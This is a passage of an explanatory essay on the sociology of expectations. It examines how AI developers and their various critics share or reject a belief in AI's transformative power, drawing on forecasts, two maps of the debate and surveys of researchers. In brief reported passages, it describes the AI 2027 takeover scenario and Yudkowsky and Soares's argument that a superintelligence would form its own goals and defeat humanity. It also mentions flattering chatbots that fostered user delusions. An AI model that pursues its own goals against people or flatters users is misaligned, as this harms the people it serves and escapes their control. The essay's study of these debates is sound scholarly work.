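# How shared expectations between AI developers and their critics shape which risks get studied

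## What is the sociology of expectations?

The sociology of expectations is the study of how beliefs about a technology's future affect what people do now. It is part of science and technology studies, the branch of social science that examines how people and institutions produce scientific knowledge and technology and live with the results. In this field, an expectation is a public statement or shared belief about what a technology will be able to do, such as a forecast, a sales promise or a warning. Sociologists of expectations study who holds an expectation, how it spreads, and how it affects funding, work and rules.

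Artificial intelligence (AI) is an unusual case for sociologists of expectations because much of the criticism rests on the same expectation as the promotion. Companies that build AI tell investors and governments that it will transform society, and many critics expect the same transformation but fear it. If shared beliefs about the future direct research money and regulation, this agreement may affect which AI risks researchers study. Most of the tools for testing that idea come from research on pig organs for transplant, industrial membranes, high-definition television and nuclear missiles.

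### How a statement about the future acts on the present

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, urged scholars to study how people use ideas about the future in the present to raise money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty, rather than try to predict the future. One of their examples is "information superhighway", the American politician Al Gore's name for the internet. The phrase is a thin description of computer networks, but it worked well politically because it gave the public a single path for the internet's development and made that path look necessary.

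Scholars call a statement performative when making it helps to change the world it describes. The change can help make the statement true, as when a rumour of a petrol shortage sends drivers to the pumps and empties them, or help make it false, as when a flood warning leads a town to build a wall that keeps the water out. Sociologists studying new technologies have mostly looked at the first kind of change. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) set out the field's shared ideas in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) sums up the mechanism they had in mind: promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true.

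In *Promising technology* (1993), the Dutch innovation scholar Harro van Lente argued that people convert promises into requirements, and he traced this at three scales. Inside the chemical company AKZO, expectations set the agenda of a research project and protected it. A community of researchers and firms formed around membrane technology before the technology they had in mind existed. In the worldwide race for high-definition television, van Lente saw the influence of a much older promise, that of technological progress itself. In 1998, van Lente and Arie Rip described expectations as "prospective structures", meaning sets of roles and tasks that nobody yet performs and that people make real by taking them on.

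Suppose a chemist finds that a certain powder pulls the salt out of seawater in a beaker. She tells a newspaper that the powder could one day give coastal towns cheap drinking water. The promise is vague, and people can repeat it without risk. The water ministry repeats it in a ten-year strategy, and two rival laboratories cite the strategy in their grant applications. Once enough people have accepted the promise, they stop asking whether the powder could make cheap water and start asking who will get it to do so, and by when. The ministry turns the promise into a requirement for a household filter that costs under $200 and lasts a year. A programme follows, with money, staff and a deadline. The programme gives the researchers some protection. When the first filters clog, everyone treats the clogging as a problem to solve rather than a reason to stop. The chemist then promises a coating that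 prevents clogging, and the sequence begins again with a narrower promise.

This is the promise-requirement cycle. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the same movement from a diffuse picture of a possible world, through specific functions, to a "protected space" of funding and projects. They add that repeated rounds may close the gap between the promise and the work, but do not always do so. The coastal town has to wait ten years to compare the promise with the result, and by then the ministry, the laboratories and a generation of doctoral students all have reasons to keep going. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, point out that a successful promise also makes the new technology look necessary.

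A warning can go through the same steps. Suppose a marine biologist says that used powder dumped at sea will poison the shellfish beds. The ministry accepts this too, and pays for five years of toxicology. Her warning counts against the chemist's plans but depends on the same premise, because the shellfish are in danger only if coastal towns use the powder by the tonne. Meanwhile, an engineer who wants to mend the town's leaking pipes cannot tie the work to an exciting future. Borup and Konrad count threats and risks as "negative" expectations, though they judged that positive expectations outnumber them in most fields of science and technology.

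Borup and Konrad describe hype-disappointment cycles, in which an expectation gathers strength for some years and then, often suddenly, loses its power to coordinate people. It may return later, in the same form or another. They cite information technology and biotechnology as examples. The Expectations Network, which scholars of the subject set up in 2002, holds that early hype is often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". In a separate paper on biotechnology, Brown wrote that the swings between hype and disappointment also buffet outside observers, including academics like himself.

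### The certainty trough

Different groups can hold different expectations of the same technology. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie asked who believed the official figures for how close a missile would land to its target. He sketched a curve of uncertainty against distance from the making of the technology. Engineers who designed and tested guidance systems were fairly uncertain, because they knew how much judgement went into the figures. People who were committed to the missiles but did not build them, such as the officials and officers who planned around them, were confident. Uncertainty rose again among opponents of the missiles and backers of a rival weapon like the bomber. MacKenzie called the dip in the middle of the curve the certainty trough.

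Brown and Michael applied the idea to xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients. In the early 1990s, genetic engineers learned to mark pig tissue with human immune traits, and many people in the field came to think the rest would be easy once surgeons could prevent the body from immediately rejecting the organ. One British company expected clinical trials in 1996. Then further immune barriers appeared, along with the fear that an animal disease might cross into humans. Around the turn of the century, Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives about what had gone wrong, and nearly all of them now thought the earlier hopes had been naive.

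The people Brown and Michael interviewed disagreed about the newer promise of embryonic stem cells. A researcher at the Roslin Institute, the Scottish laboratory that cloned Dolly the sheep, predicted that stem cells would hit the "same brick walls". A kidney surgeon did not expect this, because he considered a pig kidney in a human being unnatural but a human cell natural. Brown and Michael read this as an example of the trough, in which people close to the laboratory applied the lesson of one technology to the next and people further away did not. They call their material a "small fieldwork snapshot", so the pattern is only a lead for further research.

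Brown and Michael also amended MacKenzie's curve. A scientist who runs a company has two roles, and can be full of doubt in the lab and full of certainty in front of investors on the same day. They see this as a problem of accountability rather than hypocrisy. An entrepreneur gains as soon as the share price rises, while investors, patients and public bodies usually bear the loss if the promise fails years later, so little restrains the entrepreneur from exaggerating. The curve also changes over time. As problems with pig organs became known, fewer and fewer people remained in the confident middle.

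The certainty trough implies that, in public statements about a technology, a speaker's confidence is a poor guide to how much they know. The most confident speakers may be people who rely on the technology but did not build it. Doubt is hardly a better guide, since it can come from working on the technology directly or from loyalty to an alternative.

### Shared visions and missing research

Some beliefs about the future are too large and too widely held to trace to any one promise. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim called them sociotechnical imaginaries. Barkett quotes the definition from their 2015 book, *Dreamscapes of Modernity*: "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which people think they can reach through science and technology. In 2009, Jasanoff and Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, where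 the reactors were similar but the publics argued about different things. American officials presented the state as the careful guardian of a dangerous force, while South Korean officials presented the atom as a means of building the nation.

Barkett extends the concept from states to AI companies and stresses that alternatives to a settled vision "simply do not appear", rather than being argued against. That claim rests on a close reading of two essays by chief executives, and Barkett acknowledges that this method cannot establish whether readers believed the essays. The 2015 definition also covers only futures that people want, so it fits a promise to cure most diseases better than a prediction of human extinction. This is one reason to prefer the plainer word "expectation" when the subject includes both.

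Jasanoff uses the term co-production for the wider process in which knowledge about a technology and the institutions that govern it shape each other. In the invented example, the ministry needs a legal limit for powder in seawater and bases it on the one quantity that the toxicologists it funds know how to measure. Laboratories then measure that quantity because the law requires it, and their many measurements make the law look well founded. The test does not detect a slower kind of damage, so there is no figure for it and the rules leave it out.

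In an interview with Brown and Michael, a government regulator recalled that the committee overseeing xenotransplantation included a transplant surgeon because everyone expected whole organs to come first. It had no neurologist or neurosurgeon, although some researchers hoped to put animal cells into the human nervous system. The expectation about which application would arrive had determined which experts were on the committee. Brown and Michael's interviewees later blamed the field's narrowing around whole organs for part of what went wrong. This is one official's memory of one committee, but the same mechanism is at issue with AI.

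Research that drops out in this way may be undone science. Scott Frickel, David Hess and colleagues developed this concept in a 2010 article to describe research that social movements or other civic groups consider worth doing but that funders leave unfunded, unfinished or ignored. Scientists leave most conceivable questions unstudied, so a gap in the literature isn't evidence of anything until someone can say who needs the answer. One such group is people who live beside an oil refinery and want to know what they breathe at night.

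Undone science also differs from crowding out, where attention or money given to one risk reduces what another receives. If the townspeople want the engineer to study the leaking pipes and nobody will fund her, her study is undone science. It was crowded out only if she would have got the money without the powder, and showing that requires budgets from before and after the powder appeared.

### Criti-hype

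In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, used similar ideas to criticize his own colleagues. His essay *You're Doing It Wrong* coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts hype, a promoter's overstated claims about what a technology does or will soon do, and turns it into warnings. On Vinsel's account, both parties gain because the company looks powerful and the critic looks important.

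Two of Vinsel's examples concern social media. Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes technology companies that gather personal data to predict and modify behaviour. In the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020), former employees of such companies describe how the platforms manipulate their users. Both reached a wide public. Törnberg (2025), in *Hype, financial narratives and self-fulfilling prophecies in surveillance capitalism*, notes that Barack Obama put Zuboff's book on his annual list and that the warnings of such critics fed a general "tech backlash". Vinsel complains that neither Zuboff nor the film-makers tested whether platforms can steer what people do, though the rest of their case depends on it. Platforms tell advertisers that they can, but this is weak evidence because they are trying to sell advertising.

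The writer Cory Doctorow looked for better evidence and, on his blog Pluralistic, called it "pretty thin". His main example is Procter & Gamble, the maker of household goods, which cut $100 million a year from its online advertising and saw no fall in sales. This supports Vinsel's suspicion but doesn't settle the matter. Shoppers already know the company's soap, and Doctorow describes a market full of accounting fraud, so some of the money may have bought advertisements that nobody saw. A well-aimed political message to an undecided voter could still work. The case does show that a critic could have tested the claim before raising the alarm.

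The word has since drifted. Motherboard's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about Vinsel's essay, glossed criti-hype as "a kind of techno doomerism" and applied it to AI. Gloom is not what Vinsel objected to, however. A critic who predicts disaster after checking the promoter's claims is not engaged in criti-hype, and one who predicts mild inconvenience on the strength of a press release is. (Whether AI companies profit from warnings about their own products is a further question, and an empirical one.)

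In 2024, Vinsel returned to the subject with advice on what to study. Neil Selwyn, a professor of education at Monash University, reports this advice and applies it to his own field in *Critical Studies of Education & Technology: Start Where the Pain Is*. Vinsel had observed that scholars who say they care about suffering tend to choose technologies that barely exist, because novelty brings grants, citations and book contracts. Selwyn admits he is tempted to add to the criticism of classroom headbands that read brain waves, or of software that detects pupils' emotions, though schools hardly use either. Students and teachers suffer far more from bad ordinary software, on top of money worries and overwork. Vinsel recommends starting from a known hardship and then looking for the part technology plays in it, as Julia Ticona did when she recruited low-paid workers in phone shops and petrol stations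 and let them explain how their phones helped and harmed them.

Research that begins with the harms people already suffer cannot find a harm that has not happened yet. Selwyn partly concedes this limitation of the remedy when he grants that there may be value in watching the horizon. Waiting for a harm to appear is reasonable if it would be small or reversible. Waiting cannot work if the harm would be very large and permanent, so the case for studying such a harm in advance depends on how likely it is.

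### Expectation and truth

The sociology of expectations cannot establish that likelihood. Brown and Michael state that analysts must keep representations of the future separate from the events themselves. Showing that a belief brought in money, calmed investors or shaped a committee explains what the belief did, but not whether it is correct. Whether a suspicious origin should count against a belief at all is a separate question.

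Michalec (2025), in *Will the bubble burst?*, includes "exaggerated claims" in the definition of hype, so whoever calls a statement hype has already judged it false or inflated. Calling it an "expectation" does not imply that judgment. A charge of criti-hype therefore needs evidence that the critic accepted the promoter's claim without examining it, and that the claim overstates the facts. Sociologists are well placed to show the first, but showing the second takes engineers, economists or simply time. Ten years before Vinsel's essay, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) drew the practical lesson in *Assessing Expectations* that ethicists who start from promises about an emerging technology should not take the plausibility of those promises for granted, and need methods for assessing it.

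Brown and Michael reject as circular the idea that only immature technologies attract grand promises and that disappointment follows, because the main evidence that a technology is immature is the promises themselves. They also apply their method to doubters. When the Roslin researcher predicted that stem-cell research would hit brick walls, the prediction made it harder for stem-cell scientists to win allies. Scepticism about a technology is performative in the same way as enthusiasm, so anyone who studies the promoters' interests has to study the sceptics' too.

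Xenotransplantation shows that describing expectations about a technology is very different from forecasting its future. In Brown and Michael's interviews it is the standard story of early promise and later failure, and the head of a kidney patients' organisation said patients no longer thought it likely in the foreseeable future. But in January 2022 surgeons in Baltimore put the heart of a genetically modified pig into a man, who lived for two months, and in March 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a pig kidney into a living patient. The promoters of the 1990s were wrong about the date by a quarter of a century, but less wrong about whether it was possible. The sociology of expectations developed by studying biotechnology's disappointments, and it gives good reason to distrust timetables but weaker reason to conclude that a technology will never work.

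### AI safety, AI ethics and three kinds of critic

Two research communities study what may go wrong with AI. AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. They work on making systems pursue the goals their designers intend (alignment), understanding what happens inside them, and testing them for dangerous abilities. AI ethics researchers study fairness, privacy, accountability, labour and power in the making and use of AI. In a well-known example, *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph failed on up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The two fields overlap, and a study of dangerous medical advice from a chatbot could belong to either. But each community has its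 own conferences and funders, and readers can often tell from the name which future the researchers have in mind.

Critics of AI differ in their attitude to the capability premise, the assumption that AI is, or will soon be, powerful enough to transform society. Catastrophe-focused critics worry most about extinction, loss of human control or misuse that kills large numbers of people. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) needs the premise because a weak machine could not take over. Present-harm critics worry most about damage AI already does, such as discrimination, unsafe products, labour abuse and concentrated corporate power. They can accept, reject or ignore the premise, because the harm to a woman whom a faulty program misidentifies does not depend on what AI becomes later. Capability sceptics, such as Emily Bender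 and Alex Hanna in *The AI Con* (2025), reject the premise. Their book is also about present harms, so the same person can belong to more than one group.

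## What do AI developers and their critics both expect?

Whether developers and critics share the capability premise depends on whether it is stated in a weak or a strong form. In the weak form, AI will change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, over several decades. In the strong form, machines will soon do almost all mental work better than people, and society will change beyond recognition within a few years of that. Many people accept the weak form but reject the strong one, so "everyone agrees that AI will be transformative" can be true or false depending on which form the speaker means.

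### Who expects what

The strong form is most common among the people who run and finance AI companies. *VET* (Morris, 2026), an analysis of American public debate about AI, gives as examples essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the investors Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen. They describe a future in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or beats people at nearly every task, arrives within a few years and brings cures for disease and general abundance. By November 2025, major AI companies were saying that they would automate AI research and reach superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 2027 or 2028, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an article that researchers from opposing camps wrote together. This expectation leads mostly to research on making AI more capable and keeping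 it obedient. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published proposals for redistributing the wealth they expect AI to create.

Critics who focus on catastrophe expect the same kind of machine that developers do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent system would form its own goals, would be able to defeat humanity in pursuit of them, and would be too complex to control. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on neural networks, has at various times put the chance of doom at 10, 20 and 50 per cent. These critics want more research on alignment, and many of them want companies to slow down or stop until it succeeds. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. So did Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has become one of the industry's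 leading critics. Morris adds that some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period.

Critics who focus on present harms mostly make no forecast. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews research on programs that deny people welfare benefits, a tool that screens families for the child-welfare service in a Pennsylvania county, and the badly paid workers who label training data. These critics want more research of the same kind, such as audits of deployed systems and ways to establish who is responsible when a program makes a bad decision. They may still assume more about the technology than they have checked. Bender cites a 2022 paper in which Deborah Raji and colleagues found that most work on AI, including studies of ethical deployment, assumes the systems do what their sellers claim. For example, an auditor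 who checks whether a hiring program is fair to women may never check whether it can pick good employees.

Capability sceptics disagree about what is wrong with the premise. Bender, a linguist, argues that chatbots only manipulate the form of language, and that people make sense of any text by imagining a mind behind it, even when there is none. She therefore sees no path from today's chatbots to a thinking machine, and asks for "severe" testing of any system before use. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, objects to the current method rather than the goal. He expects systems built mainly from data and computing power to disappoint, and wants researchers to work on systems that also encode knowledge and logic explicitly.

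Morris sees a conflict between two claims that often appear together in sceptical writing, that AI barely works and that it is spreading too fast. Both can be true if buyers are too trusting. If a clinic replaces a nurse with a bad chatbot, for example, the chatbot's poor performance harms patients.

### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Two works from April 2025 allow the closest comparison between the strong form and the weak one. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a month-by-month scenario. A fictional American company uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, automates that research in 2027, and soon has systems that its staff can no longer follow. In one of the story's two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone.

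In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades. They distinguish steps that people often treat as one: researchers invent a method, such as the large language model; companies turn it into products; and people and organisations decide whether to use the products and slowly rearrange their work around them. Each step limits how fast change can happen, so fast progress in the laboratory need not bring fast change outside it. They call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and they expect people to remain in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI.

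These expectations lead to different research. If Kokotajlo and his co-authors are right, the decisive events happen inside a company before the public sees the product, and the most urgent question is whether the model has the goals its makers intended. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that benefits and harms both arise when people use AI, so researchers should concentrate on deployment. They cite, among other evidence, Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026, which proved "eerily accurate" about the technology but, as he later conceded, mostly wrong about its social effects. The popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did the delusions some users developed while talking to flattering chatbots. The AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted did not materialise.

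One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers can predict rather little about how people will use a model from knowing what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that institutions should build resilience, the ability to adapt to unforeseen harms. They also warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would themselves cause damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

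In July 2025, some authors from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who was also there, then brought Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen together with Narayanan and Kapoor to write the Asterisk article, which lists 11 points of agreement.

Much of the agreement depends on the article's definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, act alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, only faster and more cheaply. Until someone builds it, all five expect AI to behave as a normal technology. They expect people to move to other tasks when machines take over some, and industries to adopt AI gradually as they come to trust it. All five also agree that if someone built strong AGI and put it to use within ten years, things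 "would not be normal at all".

They agreed that AI might beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They also thought that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science on their own in early 2029, but at least in mathematics this prediction proved wrong within months. In June 2026, Morris cited AI solutions to long-standing problems, including the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in geometry.

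The remaining dispute is about how strong AGI could be developed, and how quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory, because it would need long feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In November 2025, the median dates for strong AGI (the year by which each forecaster thought it as likely as not) were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, all two to four years later than in April. The two sides also disagree about what would happen if companies automated AI research. *AI 2027* predicts an explosion of ability, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks, such as the lack of real-world data, to limit it.

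Both sides still recommend much the same technical research. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, and they want more work on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, understanding its internal mechanisms, and supervising systems that are hard for people to check. They also want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and an end to secrecy about rapid gains in capability. A person can therefore support a large part of the AI safety agenda without holding the strong form of the capability premise. None of the 11 points concerns discrimination, privacy or the working conditions of the people who label data, but that may only be because the group had met to compare forecasts of AI progress.

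### Two maps of the debate

By November 2026, the authors of the "normal technology" essay were putting more stress on how much AI would change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new non-profit organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and gave four theses as its worldview:

1. Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly.
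2. The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.
3. Existing institutions are a source of stability, but they need serious reform.
4. Society needs many defences against AI risks. Alignment is only one of them, and resilience is the most neglected.

Kapoor and two colleagues place these views on a chart. The vertical axis is how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis is how seriously they take downstream bottlenecks such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia. People at the top left believe that superintelligence will overcome the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives there and, "surprisingly", some of the industry's strongest critics. People at the bottom right treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology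 to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues put themselves at the top right, among those who take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously.

Their example is medicine. A determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. The usual reply is that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds the drugs. The new laboratory would then ask whether trials could run faster and still serve their purpose. It also plans to test whether AI can do open-ended research, and to measure effects on jobs.

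The chart supports the claim that developers and catastrophe-focused critics share an expectation, and it comes from people in neither group. It is also part of a launch announcement, and the founders of a new organisation have a reason to find their own corner of the chart nearly empty. (They do acknowledge that others already work there.)

Morris reached a similar grouping by another route. Her framework sorts statements about AI by valence (whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast the technology, its adoption and its effects will advance). VET is the acronym, and readers are supposed to use it to vet what they hear. She identifies four narratives that are common in the United States:

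| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | positive | strong | fast |
| Doom | negative | strong | fast |
| Denial | negative | weak | slow |
| Normalcy | neutral to positive | moderate | slow |

Hype and Doom share the same expectations of AI and differ only in whether they see the outcome as good or bad. This explains how Altman and Amodei can appear under both headings, having written hopeful essays and signed the extinction statement. The categories fit texts better than people. For example, Morris lists Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) with the literature of Denial, but their 2025 essay is her main example of Normalcy.

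Morris criticises all four narratives. She says Normalcy encourages complacency by implying that nobody needs to prepare urgently. Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected that reading in September 2025, writing that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable and that unforeseeable effects make AI a more serious challenge for policymakers. Morris's objection to their timetable is stronger because it rests on recent events, such as the rapid spread of AI coding tools through the software industry.

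### Is there one thing to have expectations about?

Both maps place people by their opinion of a single object called AI. In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (2023), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, asks how AI came to seem like a single object. She observes that people argue fiercely about whether AI is dangerous, biased or overrated, and that all these arguments assume there is an "it" with powers of its own. Investors need that assumption because they can put money into "AI" only if the word seems to name something definite. Even a harsh critic of AI in general therefore helps to sustain the impression that AI is a single thing.

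A campaigner who objects to "AI in the welfare office" puts a county's risk score for parents in the same category as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which gives the score some of that program's prestige. If she instead names the score, its supplier and the records that go into it, she can ask whether it predicts anything. Suchman recommends this kind of attention to particular techniques, where people use them and what the techniques do there.

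Bender makes the same complaint about the label, and says that the systems under it are separate and purpose-built. That is true of the protein program and of a chess engine, but less true of a single large language model, which can translate, write computer code and summarise a contract. Suchman's point is strongest against sweeping talk of "AI", and weaker against people who have a particular general-purpose model in mind. Her practical advice still applies to them, since someone can study a specific model in a specific workplace.

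Even critics who agree with Suchman have trouble acting on her advice. *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble*, an essay published by the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), describes a job market full of posts for AI specialists, where scholars have to smuggle in worthier interests under the AI label. Its author admits to having "finely honed the art" of doing this.

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), another essay for the Knight Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi trace the shared expectation to the science fiction of the 1990s. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of an approaching "Singularity", when machines would pass human intelligence and people would become either extinct or godlike. Farrell and Shalizi point out that this story is at least twenty years older than the language models that now seem to fulfil it. Its age does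 not make it false, but they have a better argument, which is that a large model is a social technology, a means of reorganising relations among people, like a market or a bureaucracy. They think it is a mistake to see it as an agent in the making. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is indirectly in contact with the many people who wrote its training text.

Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that AI may turn out to be very important. They want social scientists and computer scientists to map its consequences as they happen, the way social scientists once studied the upheavals of the Industrial Revolution.

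Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, rejects both the strong and the weak form. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk she gave in November, Watters (2026) argues that stories of doom, abundance and normality are all ways of telling people to surrender to something inevitable. In her view, calling AI normal places it in the familiar story of progress, in which technology moves in one direction and everyone adjusts. Following the historian David Noble, she argues that companies and armed forces chose the direction of earlier automation to suit their own interests, and that people can refuse it. She also denies that AI works as its sellers advertise.

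Watters concedes that her reading of Narayanan and Kapoor may be ungenerous, and in one respect it is, because they reject the idea that technology determines its own future and say that people have many opportunities to shape its effects. Still, the shaping they describe mostly happens while AI spreads, and one of the 11 points in the Asterisk article is that this spread is generally good. Watters wants to leave open whether a school should use AI at all. The sociologist Mark Carrigan says he often meets a related objection to his own work on language models, which is that critics who assume the models will spread help them to spread. This objection applies the performative effect of expectations to critics, who can have that effect without exaggerating anything.

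### What AI researchers expect

Almost everyone quoted so far speaks in public for a living or for a cause. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, reports interviews with 25 AI specialists in the United Kingdom, mostly conducted between 2017 and 2019. Nearly all the interviewees were academics, and 19 belonged to one robotics and AI centre run jointly by two universities.

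The interviewees disagreed about what AI is, and some doubted that anyone could define it. They worried that hype would lead people to expect or fear more than the field could deliver. Many also admitted to slightly exaggerating their promises to win funding. Galanos concludes that AI researchers must either "play the game of overpromising" or ally themselves with people who predict doom. On this account, researchers can repeat an expectation for years without believing it, much as Brown and Michael's entrepreneur was confident with investors but doubtful in the laboratory. The interviews show how this pressure works, but the sample is small and local and predates ChatGPT, so it cannot establish how common the pressure is today.

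*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London (UCL), has a much larger sample. The team invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take part between 20 June and 22 July 2024, and analysed 4,260 completed responses from people working in more than 90 countries. About three-quarters worked in universities or research organisations. The response rate was 7.6 per cent. The team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand, giving each up to three labels. Only 3.4 per cent of the answers concerned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1).

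O'Donovan and colleagues say this corrects the public debate, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. The low figure for existential risk is striking, given how much attention extinction receives, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Answers were split among around 50 labels, so every worry got a small share, and existential risk came close to privacy (4.0 per cent) and bias (4.5 per cent). The team also had separate labels for alignment and control (4.0 per cent) and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent). Together with existential risk, these cover at most 8.4 per cent of answers, which is still a small minority but more than twice the share for existential risk alone. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the survey also came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

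Researchers can also believe a risk is possible without it being their chief worry. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Half of them answered 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential threat. O'Donovan and colleagues also object to the framing. But a researcher could, without contradiction, give extinction a 5 per cent chance in one survey and name misinformation as the main worry in the other.

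The UCL survey also measured the capability premise more directly by asking researchers whether AGI is inevitable. Of those asked, 51 per cent agreed, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent did neither. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, describes a "sense of technological inevitability", which is a strong phrase for a bare majority. The question did not define AGI or specify a date, so a person who expects it in 2028 and one who expects it in 2150 would both have agreed. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate poll of 475 AAAI members, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

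Researchers' worries varied with whether they thought AGI was inevitable. About 5 per cent of those who did named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. Only 2 per cent of the first group named hype, compared with 10 per cent of the second. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it cannot establish whether the belief causes the worry.

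O'Donovan and colleagues suggest that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people further from the technology are more confident about it. Their comparison with the public does not fit this very well. Fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers they surveyed said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36 per cent of respondents in a 2023 survey of the British public expected no such benefit. MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict the greatest confidence among investors and officials committed to AI, but O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed neither as a group.

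Not all sides assume that AI will have transformative power. Many company leaders and investors accept the strong form of the capability premise, as do the critics who fear extinction, though the dates they give range from 2027 to the mid-2030s. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the weak form. Farrell and Shalizi treat it as a possibility, and critics of present harms don't need it for their work. Bender and Watters reject both forms, and Suchman objects to the question itself. Among AI researchers, those who think AGI will arrive at some unspecified date outnumber those who think it won't by about two to one, but a quarter take neither side.

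## What happened when earlier technologies were expected to be all-powerful?

It is too early to compare today's expectations of AI with the outcome, but the comparison is possible for recombinant DNA in the 1970s, nanotechnology around 2000 and the American missile shield of the 1980s. The people who warned about recombinant DNA and nanotechnology mostly shared the promoters' belief in the technology's power. The computer scientists who criticized the missile shield, by contrast, denied that anyone could make it work reliably.

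### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often so that bacteria can copy it. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a doctoral student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus suspected of causing cancer, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The class's instructor was alarmed and telephoned Berg, who eventually dropped the experiment. In July 1974, after other laboratories had learned to splice genes, Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to pause certain kinds of work. They met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume.

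The promoters and critics of recombinant DNA research were largely the same people. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote that the method "promises to revolutionize the practice of molecular biology", while admitting it had no practical application yet. High hopes also affected how much danger some scientists would accept. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier meeting on tumour viruses that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives cancer research would save.

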